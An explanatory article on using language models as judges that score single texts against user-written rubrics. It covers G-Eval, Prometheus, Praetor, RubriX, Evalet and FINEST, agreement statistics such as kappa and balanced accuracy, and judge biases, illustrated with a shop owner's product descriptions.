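# Judging single texts against user-stated criteria with language models

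## How a language model judges one text against a stated requirement

A language model judge is a large language model that assesses text written by a person or another model. The practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread quickly from 2023 because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures cannot be given instructions about what to look for. The user states a requirement in ordinary language, and the judge returns a score, a pass or fail, or written comments. Developers use judges to compare models, filter what a product shows its users, and label training data.

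Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a product description that stays under 80 words, includes the price and avoids jargon. Each requirement is a criterion, and a written set of criteria is a rubric. A rubric can also describe what each score level means or give some criteria more weight than others. A rubric made up only of yes-or-no questions is a checklist.

### What the judge receives and returns

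The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge as a function of four inputs: the type of assessment, the criteria, the text and, optionally, a reference answer. In the shop's case, the judge would receive the owner's request, the criterion "avoids jargon", the draft description and perhaps an older description that the owner liked. It can return a result, an explanation of that result, and feedback. The result may be a score such as 3 out of 5, a plain "no", or a preference for this draft over another. Feedback proposes a change, such as replacing "IP67-rated" with "survives a drop in the sink".

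The prompts behind such verdicts are short but detailed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) print theirs in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their template for medical conversations gives the judge a conversation and one criterion, and requires an explanation and a true-or-false answer. Much of the template deals with foreseeable misreadings. A criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the text need not contain all of them. If a criterion describes a fault ("is overly verbose"), "true" means that the text has the fault, not that the text is good.

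The rule about criteria with several parts affects how the owner should word them. If "names the price and avoids jargon" is a single criterion, a "no" doesn't show which part failed. Splitting it into two criteria requires an extra model call but shows which part to fix.

Some criteria do not need a language model as judge. A few lines of code can check the 80-word count, and the price is nearly as easy to check. Pombal and colleagues ran twelve judges on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Judging one criterion at a time, the models matched the program on 81% to 91% of verdicts. They were therefore wrong roughly once in every five to eleven verdicts, even though these requirements leave no room for opinion. What counts as jargon depends on the reader, so a model can help there in a way that code cannot.

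### One text alone, or two side by side

Pointwise judging scores one text by itself, while pairwise judging chooses the better of two. Li and colleagues point out that the two can disagree, since a text that scores 5 may lose a direct comparison against a text that scores 4. They add that pairwise judgments may be circular, ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. Pointwise judging is better suited to a stated requirement because a pairwise judge can name a winner even when neither text is publishable, such as when both drafts run to 120 words and the limit is lower.

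Language models that score a single text can favour scores by their position in the rubric, much as pairwise judges favour answers by their position in the prompt. The standard remedy for pairwise judges is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, but a single text has no rival to swap with. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias by shuffling the rubric's score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias would then pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also affected the scores.

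These shifts are large enough to change decisions. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, reordering the rubric changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the problem, and the first three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit. Averaging brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for judges that already had a strong bias.

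### From word overlap to G-Eval

Before language models could do this work, researchers often scored a generated text by how much it resembled a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known measures of this kind, calculate the overlap in wording between the two (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*). That overlap doesn't show whether a draft meets the shop owner's requirements. A 120-word draft full of trade terms may share far more of its vocabulary with an approved description than a plain 60-word draft with the right price. The owner would also need an approved description of the product before scoring a new one. These measures also tracked general quality poorly. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of ROUGE with human ratings of news summaries in the SummEval dataset and found average rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.21.

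Researchers at Microsoft built G-Eval, which is now obsolete as a system, though later researchers have kept testing its scoring rule. Its prompt contained a description of the task, a definition of one criterion with its scale, and evaluation steps that the model had written beforehand. These steps needed checking, since one set printed in the paper specifies a scale of 1 to 10 but gives 5 as the highest score. The model then filled in a form with a number.

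Taken directly, the numbers were crude. One digit tended to dominate, often 3 on a five-point scale, and because the model kept to whole numbers many texts tied. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probability that the model gave to each possible score, multiplied each score by its probability and added up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the weighted score is 2.4 + 2.0 = 4.4. Another draft with 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on 5 gets 4.1. Taking the most likely score would have given both drafts a 4. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers per text and used the frequencies instead. This workaround is still relevant because most model providers do not give users these probabilities.

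With GPT-4, G-Eval reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings on SummEval. The same judge reached 0.502 without the weighting, so the weighting added little. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) provides better evidence for weighting. It compared the weighted mean with the single most likely judgment in 120 cases, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them. Other teams have trained models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus. To turn a score such as 4.4 into a decision, the owner must still choose a cut-off, and a finer score does not show where the cut-off belongs.

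### One output, or the average over many

Sample-level assessment, which some papers call instance-level or segment-level, concerns one output at a time. System-level assessment concerns the average or rank of a model or product over many outputs. The shop owner works at the sample level when revising a draft, blocking a description that omits the price, or choosing one of four candidate texts. She works at the system level when deciding which of two models should write the whole catalogue. An average can be reliable even when single verdicts are not, because errors that affect all models equally largely cancel out. But averaging does not correct individual mistakes, such as a verdict that blocks a good description.

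### Measuring whether a judge is right

Testing a judge, or meta-evaluation, means comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that early studies mostly did this by correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. But a judge that always gave one point less than the owner would correlate perfectly with the owner and still fail every description the owner had scored exactly at the pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges, likewise concluded that a high correlation with people does not guarantee human-level agreement.

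For yes-or-no verdicts the obvious figure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. Take 100 descriptions, of which 90 really do avoid jargon, and a judge that passes everything. Raw agreement is 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on texts that meet the criterion (here 100%) and on texts that do not (0%), which gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

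kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The labels are "pass" 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are "pass" 100% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Correlation is undefined because the judge's verdicts never vary.

A judge that catches 8 of the 10 descriptions with jargon and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 good ones has a raw agreement of 89%, one point below the judge that passes everything. Its balanced accuracy is 85% and its kappa is about 0.53. Although those figures are respectable, 9 of the 17 descriptions it would block are fine. The chance that a "no" is correct depends on how common real failures are, which balanced accuracy leaves out by design.

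Researchers disagree about which figure should be the main one reported. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against kappa because it changes with the proportion of good and bad texts. With the same error rates, and so the same balanced accuracy, the judge just described would have a kappa of 0.70 on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad descriptions. They favor balanced accuracy for comparing models because it shows how much a judge shrinks the real difference. If the judge makes errors at the same rate on both models, the gap it measures between their pass rates equals the real gap multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). At a balanced accuracy of 85%, a real gap of 20 points is measured as 14.

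*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recommends kappa or a similar statistic as the headline number. It tested 21 judges and found raw agreement of about 85% on MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise human preferences, but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement doesn't explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa near 0.78. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties. Whether kappa or balanced accuracy is the better choice depends on the labels. Balanced accuracy is easier to compare across test sets when the labels are matters of fact, such as word counts. When the labels are another reader's opinion, as with jargon, kappa is informative, but only for comparing judges tested on the same texts.

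Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same on MT-Bench (0.47 and 0.49), but on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, their kappas were 0.28 and 0.88. Getting the same verdict on repeated runs does not show that a judge is right. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, but it had the strongest bias towards one answer position of any judge tested.

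On the same data, a judge can have low sample-level agreement with humans and high system-level agreement. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The median kappa between a judge and the votes was 0.22. Han and Kim then ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, ordered only two of the 36 pairs of models differently from the human ranking, while GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, ordered 15 differently. The low kappas are partly due to the votes, because each comparison has only one user's vote, and some of those votes are surely odd.

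### Position, length and family

Some judges have consistent biases. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference for either answer position, whereas with Qwen 3 8B one position won about 69% of the time. Length had a tiny effect on all 21 judges under the study's single pairwise prompt, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models favoured longer answers and that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Judges also favour their own writing. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This bias can persist even when the criteria are objective. On programming tests, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at 20 times the rate for unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. A majority vote among five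 models from different families cut that ratio to about four.

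## Prometheus, a model trained to score by the user's own rubric

Prometheus (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) is a model trained to judge by rubrics that users write themselves, whereas G-Eval and most of the judges described so far are general models that follow a prompt. At the time, GPT-4 was the only practical judge for such rubrics, because even an open model with 70 billion parameters handled them badly. But using GPT-4 to score four model families in four sizes on 1,000 prompts could cost more than $2,000. OpenAI could also change the model without notice, which made earlier evaluations hard to repeat.

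Prometheus has 13 billion parameters and is long out of date. But its training data is still in use, and its tests show what a judge model learns when another model writes that data.

### Writing texts to fit a score

The training set, called the Feedback Collection, contains about 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 instructions and 100,000 responses with feedback. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of it:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand. Each one describes a criterion and what every score from 1 to 5 means.
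2. They repeatedly showed GPT-4 four of these rubrics, asked for a new one, and had GPT-4 paraphrase the results. Ten rounds brought the total to about 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that a user might plausibly type. The criterion had to matter for the answer, but the instruction could not mention it. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer to each instruction that would earn a 5.
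4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more responses, one for each score, and feedback explaining each score.

The prompt gave GPT-4 a score, such as 3, and asked it to write a response that would deserve that score. It also asked for as many sentences as in the reference answer, so that Prometheus would not learn to reward length. Each score has 20,000 responses, which keeps Prometheus from favouring any one of them.

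One rubric from the tests is close to the shop owner's criterion about jargon. It asks whether a non-expert can understand the response:

| Score | Description, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | So full of jargon that a non-expert cannot follow it |
| 2 | Explains some things but still relies heavily on jargon |
| 3 | Fairly clear, though a non-expert could still struggle |
| 4 | Mostly understandable, with a few complex terms |
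| 5 | Completely clear, with no reliance on jargon |

Prometheus needs an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer. In one example, the instruction asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a middle-school student. The response mentions chloroplasts and gives the chemical formula for glucose, while the reference answer compares plants to chefs gathering ingredients. Prometheus and GPT-4 both gave the response a 3. Prometheus wrote that the response should explain terms such as "chlorophyll" and add an analogy. GPT-4 praised the response for analogies it doesn't contain, but the people who compared the two pieces of feedback called them a tie. Both pieces of feedback cover the response as a whole, whereas Evalet, a later tool, ties its feedback to particular passages.

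Prometheus writes its feedback before its score. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on what came before, so the score can draw on the faults listed in the feedback. If the score came first, the feedback could only justify it. Putting feedback first was standard advice in 2023, but *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that moving the critique improves some measures and worsens others, so the best order depends on what the user wants from the judge.

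### Results on new rubrics

Kim and colleagues compared Prometheus's scores with human scores on 45 texts, each with its own rubric, leaving out mathematics and programming. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance, since a correlation of 0.897 over 45 texts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94. The lead over GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance.

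The annotators also compared the judges' written feedback, preferring Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical.

The feedback that annotators preferred was not always correct. In one of the paper's examples, a man faces a pole just after sunrise, and its shadow falls to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. The response being assessed answered "east". GPT-4's feedback gave the right answer, but annotators marked it down as abstract. Prometheus's more detailed feedback gave the answer as west, which is also wrong. In a programming example, Prometheus gave full marks to a program that was meant to count one word but counted every word in the file, a bug that GPT-4 found.

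Kim and colleagues ran much larger tests with GPT-4's scores as the reference labels. On 1,000 new texts that GPT-4 had written to order, with 50 rubrics absent from training, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with GPT-4's. The correlation fell to about 0.47 on each of three established benchmarks with shorter, plainer instructions. The researchers attributed the drop to the different style of instruction.

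They also trained smaller versions of Prometheus with 7 billion parameters, leaving out one component at a time. The table gives correlations with GPT-4's labels, first on the texts written to order and then on Vicuna Bench, an established benchmark.

| Version | New rubrics, texts written to order | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
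| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance the most on both sets. With a good answer to compare against, the judge does not have to work out what one would contain. But someone has to supply that answer for every instruction. The shop owner, for example, would need an ideal description of each product before she could score a draft.

A judge that was never given the rubrics still reached a correlation of 0.745, even though the rubrics were new. One likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote each instruction to suit its rubric, so the instruction reveals the criterion. Another is that a text written to deserve a 1 is probably bad in several ways. In either case, a high correlation on this kind of test is weak evidence that a judge applies the stated criterion.

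### Prometheus 2, and a check against people

Prometheus had no built-in way to compare two texts, so the researchers had it score each text separately and repeated the scoring until the scores differed. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) wanted one open judge that could both score single texts and compare pairs. They formed all ten pairs from the five responses to each instruction and took the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback comparing the two responses, which produced 200,000 pairwise examples with the same 1,000 criteria.

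The researchers trained one copy of a model on pointwise scoring and another on pairwise comparison, and then merged the two. In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average of the numbers that make up each model:

merged model = α × pointwise judge + (1 − α) × pairwise judge

The final models use a more elaborate form of merging. The merged judge built from Mixtral 8x7B had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's scores, compared with 0.625 for a judge trained on pointwise data alone and 0.595 for one trained on pointwise and pairwise data together. Merging also raised the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with people from about 75% to 79%. Merging two judges trained on the same format did not help, so the gain came from combining the formats. Kim and colleagues could not fully explain why merging works.

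One of the same paper's benchmarks, FLASK, has scores from both GPT-4 and people, so it allows a better test of what a model learns from GPT-4's data. The table shows each judge's correlation with both sets of scores.

| Judge | With GPT-4 | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 13B | 0.462 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B, no judge training | 0.448 | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, built on Mistral | 0.617 | 0.545 |
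| Mixtral 8x7B, no judge training | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B, built on Mixtral | 0.659 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.679 |

Every judge agreed more with GPT-4 than with people, so a test against GPT-4 alone would have overstated their agreement with people. The original Prometheus scored 0.449, far below the 0.897 from the 45-text study.

But the training also raised agreement with people, not only with GPT-4. Both measures rose by 0.17 for the smaller model, and by 0.14 and 0.18 respectively for the larger one. A gap between the two columns doesn't prove that a judge has copied GPT-4, since the widest gap in the table belongs to Claude 3 Opus, a general model from another company. Language models may share biases in scoring that people do not, and human scores are probably noisier, which lowers any correlation with them.

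The Prometheus models look best on texts that GPT-4 wrote to match a given score, where the larger Prometheus 2 reached 0.898. GPT-4 itself reached only about 0.74 on such texts when it scored them without knowing the intended score. The Prometheus models had learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when it aims for a 2 or a 4, which few users need a judge to do.

Prometheus 2 works only in the two formats it was trained on, a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two texts. A user who wants a ten-point scale or a checklist needs a different model.

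### Praetor: criteria for each request

Other teams had trained judges with one set of criteria per type of task, so every writing request shared the same list. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Praetor* that such lists often don't fit individual requests. Factual correctness is essential in a report on the state of AI but not in a poem, though both are writing tasks. Creativity improves a suggested travel itinerary but is irrelevant to recommending a classic Tang poem.

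The researchers therefore had a language model write separate criteria for each question. Two models, GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V2.5, then scored the responses and wrote critiques, and the researchers discarded examples if the two scores disagreed. This left about 947,000 examples in Chinese and English. Some included both criteria and a reference answer, some only one of these, and some neither, so Praetor, unlike Prometheus, does not depend on a reference answer.

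Training with criteria for each question helped slightly. Across the pointwise benchmarks, Praetor's average correlation with the reference labels was 0.76, compared with 0.73 for a version trained with one list of criteria per task type. In pairwise tests, 65.7% of Praetor's correct verdicts held up when the order was swapped, compared with 63.4% for the other version.

Praetor has 7 billion parameters. On a test set labelled by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, it reached 0.88 and GPT-4o mini reached 0.87. On LLMEval, which crowd workers labelled, Praetor reached 0.66 and GPT-4o mini 0.69. GPT-4o mini dropped by a similar amount, so Praetor's training alone does not explain its lower figure on LLMEval. The general model that Praetor started from reached 0.56 on LLMEval, so the training did bring its scores closer to people's. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that Praetor may have inherited biases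 from the models that labelled its data, and that they have no good way to find them.

### RubriX: scoring without writing

Prometheus and Praetor both write text for every verdict and read the whole rubric each time. This becomes slow and expensive with a long rubric and many texts. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, October 2026) avoids both steps.

RubriX converts the text under assessment, together with its criterion, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It converts each level description into a vector in the same way. It then measures how closely the text's vector points in the same direction as each level's vector, using the cosine of the angle between them, and turns the results into probabilities:

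probability of level k = exp(100 × cos_k) / sum of exp(100 × cos_j) over all levels j

Suppose the cosine is 0.52 for level 4, 0.50 for level 3, and much lower for the rest. Multiplying by 100 gives 52 and 50, and the formula turns that difference of 2 into probabilities of about 88% for level 4 and 12% for level 3. Because the level vectors don't depend on the text, RubriX can compute them once and reuse them for every text.

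RubriX's training set has 34,261 examples, about two-thirds of them from the Feedback Collection. Training penalises scores that are several levels off more heavily than scores that are one level off. On 6,749 judgments with new rubrics, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options, did so 57.1% of the time, and Qwen3-8B, the general model RubriX is built on, did so 49.8% of the time when only prompted to judge.

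About three-quarters of those test judgments also come from the Feedback Collection, so GPT-4 wrote most of the texts and their labels. The lead largely disappears when people supply the labels. Jev was the most accurate judge on six of eight sets labelled by people, and it beat RubriX by 14 points on one set of legal checklists. The most relevant benchmark is BiGGen, where each task has its own five-level rubric and people assigned the scores. When ranking several responses to the same task, RubriX had an average rank correlation of 0.434 with people, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.527 without any extra training, so specialised training made the model worse on this test.

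RubriX's clear advantage is speed. It takes about 28 milliseconds per judgment however long the rubric is. Qwen3-8B took 516 milliseconds with five level descriptions of 3,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), but 32 with descriptions of ten tokens, so RubriX would save almost no time on the shop owner's short rubric. The test also favoured RubriX, which could reuse its stored level vectors, because the researchers had switched off the feature that lets a general model reuse its work on a repeated opening. With that feature on and the rubric placed first in the prompt, the gap would probably shrink.

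RubriX also gives no reasons for its verdicts. It never processes the text and a level description together, so Paramasivam and Rajkumar warn that it is limited when a verdict depends on checking a specific fact, such as whether a product description gives the right price.

### Specialised judges and the general models of 2026

Current research often prompts a general model instead of using a specialised judge. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses Qwen3.6-27B to check each criterion separately. *GenRubric* (2026), which trains models to write rubrics, uses Qwen3.5-27B as its judge, and its main conclusion held when GLM-5.2 replaced that judge. Both Qwen models are open, so a user can keep a fixed version and run it privately, which addresses two of the original complaints about GPT-4.

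Direct comparisons mostly favour general models too. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested specialised judges on custom criteria and found that on average they did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size. The ShieldGemma models did little better than random guessing, but their makers built them as safety filters rather than to follow a user's rubric, so the test is a little unfair to them. *JudgePanel* (2026) compared judges on benchmarks with known preferred answers and found that specialised ones, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models. Its own compact judge, which considers several perspectives before deciding, still ranked above much larger models, which suggests that good training can help, at least for choosing between answers.

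The size of the general model also matters. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), several judge models used the same rubrics to compare human writing with the output of Muse Spark 1.1, a recent general model. The stronger judges, including GPT-5.6, preferred the human writing. Qwen3.5-27B preferred Muse Spark's stories and Wikipedia articles, but agreed with the other judges on sections of research papers. Even strong general models have trouble with difficult criteria. On the hard part of the benchmark *RubricEval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of about 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

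General models have made specialised rubric judges unnecessary for most users. A shop owner with a few thousand descriptions and a short rubric gains little from training one, and she loses the freedom to change the format. A specialised judge is still cheaper and faster for a company that applies the same long rubric to millions of texts and does not need written reasons. Training RubriX took less than three hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so the computing is cheap. Good labels are harder to get. They should come from the people whose standards the judge is meant to apply, because labels from another model would train it to apply the rubric as that model does.

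## Evalet, a tool that gives feedback on the parts of a text

If a judge gives a product description 2 out of 5 for plain language, the shop owner still has to work out which sentence failed and why. Two descriptions that both score 2 may have different faults. Written feedback like Prometheus's helps, but she must match each comment to a passage herself, which is impractical for 400 descriptions.

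*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that judges passages instead of whole texts. In one example, an explanation of T cells, a type of immune cell, for a young child describes the cells as "shooting their special microscopic guns". The phrase makes the text more engaging but less age-appropriate, because it uses war imagery. A middling overall score would not show either effect.

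### From fragments to a score

The user uploads a set of texts and describes each criterion in ordinary language. A single prompt then takes a general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the published version, through these steps for each text and criterion:

1. Read the whole text and note down observations. Without this step, the model often overlooked things.
2. Copy out every fragment that is relevant to the criterion.
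3. Analyse each fragment and write a short label for what it does, which the paper calls its function.
4. Rate each function as aligned or misaligned with the criterion.
5. Summarise the ratings in a paragraph about the whole text.

Take an invented description of a camping lantern: "IP67-rated housing. Runs for 40 hours, enough for a long weekend. Output: 450 lumens. Folds flat to fit in a coat pocket. £29." If the criterion is that a non-expert can understand the text, the result might be:

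| Fragment | Function | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| IP67-rated housing | Cites a technical standard without explaining it | Misaligned |
| enough for a long weekend | Turns a number into everyday terms | Aligned |
| Output: 450 lumens | Uses a unit that few buyers know | Misaligned |
| to fit in a coat pocket | Compares the size with a familiar object | Aligned |

The score is the share of aligned functions, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The owner can see which two fragments to rewrite.

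Evalet then groups similar functions from all the texts. It compares the labels rather than the fragments, so "IP67-rated housing" could be grouped with "aptX HD codec" from a headphone description, even though they share no words. A large group of misaligned functions points to a recurring problem with the model that writes the descriptions, which the owner may be able to fix with one change to that model's instructions. A group with mixed ratings may mean that the judge is inconsistent. In one set of advertisements, the judge gave the metaphor "Illuminate your next chapter" a positive rating but rated "Calm is just a drop away!" negatively as unoriginal. The user can correct such ratings, and Evalet adds the corrections to the prompt as examples for the next run.

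The score is crude because every function counts equally. Adding four plain sentences to the lantern description would raise its score from 50% to 75% without removing any jargon. If the criterion were accuracy, a wrong price would count no more than a wrong colour.

Even so, the score picked the answer that people preferred from a pair 80% of the time, compared with 76% when the same model scored each whole answer from 1 to 5. Some of that lead may come from Evalet's finer scale, since the 1-to-5 judge sometimes gave two poor answers the same score. On a harder set of chat questions, the figures were 56% and 53%, both close to guessing. Judging fragments separately can also miss context. When a user asked how to pop a balloon by stabbing it, Evalet marked several sentences of the answer as harmful.

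### A study with ten users

Kim and colleagues recruited ten people at their institution, all of whom had worked on projects with language models. Each person used Evalet for one task and a comparison version for another. The comparison version gave each text one score, a one-paragraph explanation and a one-line summary. It also highlighted the relevant passages but did not label or rate them individually. Both versions drew on the same underlying judgments.

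The texts were 100 short horror stories and 100 social media advertisements, all written by GPT-4o mini. Participants had 15 minutes per task to list faults in the texts and errors in the judging.

| Average per person | Evalet | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Judging errors found | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Faults found in the texts | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix those faults (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |

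The differences in judging errors and in confidence are barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 for both), and the difference in faults found is not significant (p = 0.09). The study had no reference labels, so a "judging error" was any rating that a participant disagreed with or found inconsistent. Evalet also showed several ratings per text, which gave participants more ratings to disagree with.

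The change in trust is easier to interpret. With the comparison version, some participants accepted the judge's scores without much checking, and one moved on whenever a text scored 100% and had a plausible summary. Others ignored the judge and read the texts themselves. With Evalet, participants learned which kinds of rating they agreed with and relied on those. One participant said he did not trust the judge more, but that "it is easier to verify my trust".

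The participants found the two versions about equally demanding. Some said they lost sight of a text's structure and coherence when using Evalet. Users also can't easily notice a fault in a passage that the judge never picked out.

### Pointing to the right passage

Feedback that is easy to check can still be wrong or useless. Suppose a judge fails the lantern description and comments that "IP67-rated" is jargon. That comment can have four separate properties:

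- It points to the right passage if the phrase really is a fault.
- It gives the true reason if the phrase is what led the judge to fail the text.
- It matches the score if a fault of that size deserves a fail.
- It helps revision if rewriting the phrase makes the description better.

The researchers measured whether Evalet finds the right passages. They did not test whether the reasons it gives are the true ones, and their only evidence on revision is how confident people felt. The match with the score is partly guaranteed, because Evalet calculates the score from its ratings of the fragments.

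The researchers tested how well Evalet picks out passages, using machine-written texts in which people had marked errors. Evalet found 90% of the marked sentences, compared with 84% for a judge that scored first and picked out passages afterwards. But about four in ten of the sentences Evalet picked out were unmarked.

Translation researchers have long assessed translations using error spans, which are marked passages with an error category and often a reason. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark passages in translations, news articles and summaries of data, and found moderate agreement with people. In a preliminary test, Llama 3.3's agreement with the reference marks fell by almost half when the prompt left out the detailed guidelines. Requiring the model to give reasons made little difference to agreement.

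Newer models still mark different errors than people do, but people also differ from each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares the error spans marked by models and people using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an annotator misses errors or marks extra ones. F1 was 0.51 between two people and 0.39 to 0.44 between a model and a person, even though any overlap between two spans counted as a match. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between people and 0.12 to 0.17 between models and people. So a user is likely to dispute many small corrections, whether a model or a colleague suggests them.

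Omissions are a particular problem for this kind of feedback because a missing price, for example, leaves nothing in the description to mark. At least 80% of the positions that the models gave for error spans also did not match the words they had quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues searched for the quoted words instead. That would be the better method for similar tools too.

### FINEST and revising with feedback

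*FINEST* (Lee et al., 2026) tested whether feedback improves a text when a model revises it. The test used Korean questions on controversial subjects, which models often answer evasively. GPT-4o assessed the answers for content (mainly potential harm), logic, and appropriateness (whether they address the question). In the error-based scheme, it identified the faulty sentence, chose one of ten error types and explained the fault. In the score-based scheme, it gave each category a score from 1 to 7 with a written justification.

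One question asked whether people in Korea view homosexuality negatively. The answer mentioned a military law and improving attitudes but didn't say yes or no. The error-based feedback marked the whole answer as "unresponsive". The score-based feedback gave it a 3 for appropriateness and said it did not explain how negative attitudes currently are. With either kind of feedback, the revised answer began by addressing the question directly.

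Five of the paper's authors reviewed the feedback on 53 samples and found 80.2% of it acceptable, with almost no difference between the schemes. They rejected feedback only if it missed real faults, and accepted feedback that reported nonexistent ones, so the share that was fully correct must be lower. The error-based feedback in particular reported too many logic errors, often apparent problems that another part of the answer resolved.

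GPT-4o then revised 3,000 answers in four ways. The table shows how far each one reduced the share of faulty sentences.

| Guidance for the revision | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% | 21% |
| List of error types only | 35% | 7% | 14% |
| Error-based feedback | 38% | 12% | 24% |
| Score-based feedback | 29% | 16% | 33% |

Error-based and score-based feedback both beat unguided revision in every category. For content, though, the list of error types alone did nearly as well as error-based feedback and better than score-based feedback, so giving the writing model the criteria is worth trying before adding a judge. Score-based feedback worked best for logic and appropriateness, perhaps because a justification can describe what the answer as a whole lacks.

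GPT-4o wrote the feedback, revised the answers and assessed the results, so part of the gain may reflect only its own standards. Professional annotators also preferred the answers revised with score-based feedback to the originals in 88% of 150 comparisons. This is good evidence that the answers improved, but it doesn't show how much the feedback contributed, because the annotators did not see answers revised without feedback.

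*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* provides some evidence that feedback quality matters. One round of revision with a judge's feedback raised average scores on medical and scientific questions in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B produced larger gains than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B in every comparison, even though the same models revised the answers.

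Correct feedback can fail if it is incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why a rule-based system had denied a request. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing because its assets were too high and it already owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would be turned down again. Among explanations that fully covered at least one correct reason, 37% named nothing the person could change to get approval.

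Language model judges passed nearly all of these explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge detected the problem when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The study did not involve judging texts, but the same problem arises whenever a text must meet several criteria. If the lantern description is too long and lacks a price, feedback about its length alone will lead to a second rejection. Asking for every rule behind the denial improved the explanations from every open model that had room to improve, so the shop owner should ask her judge to list every criterion the description fails.

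### Feedback that does not match the score

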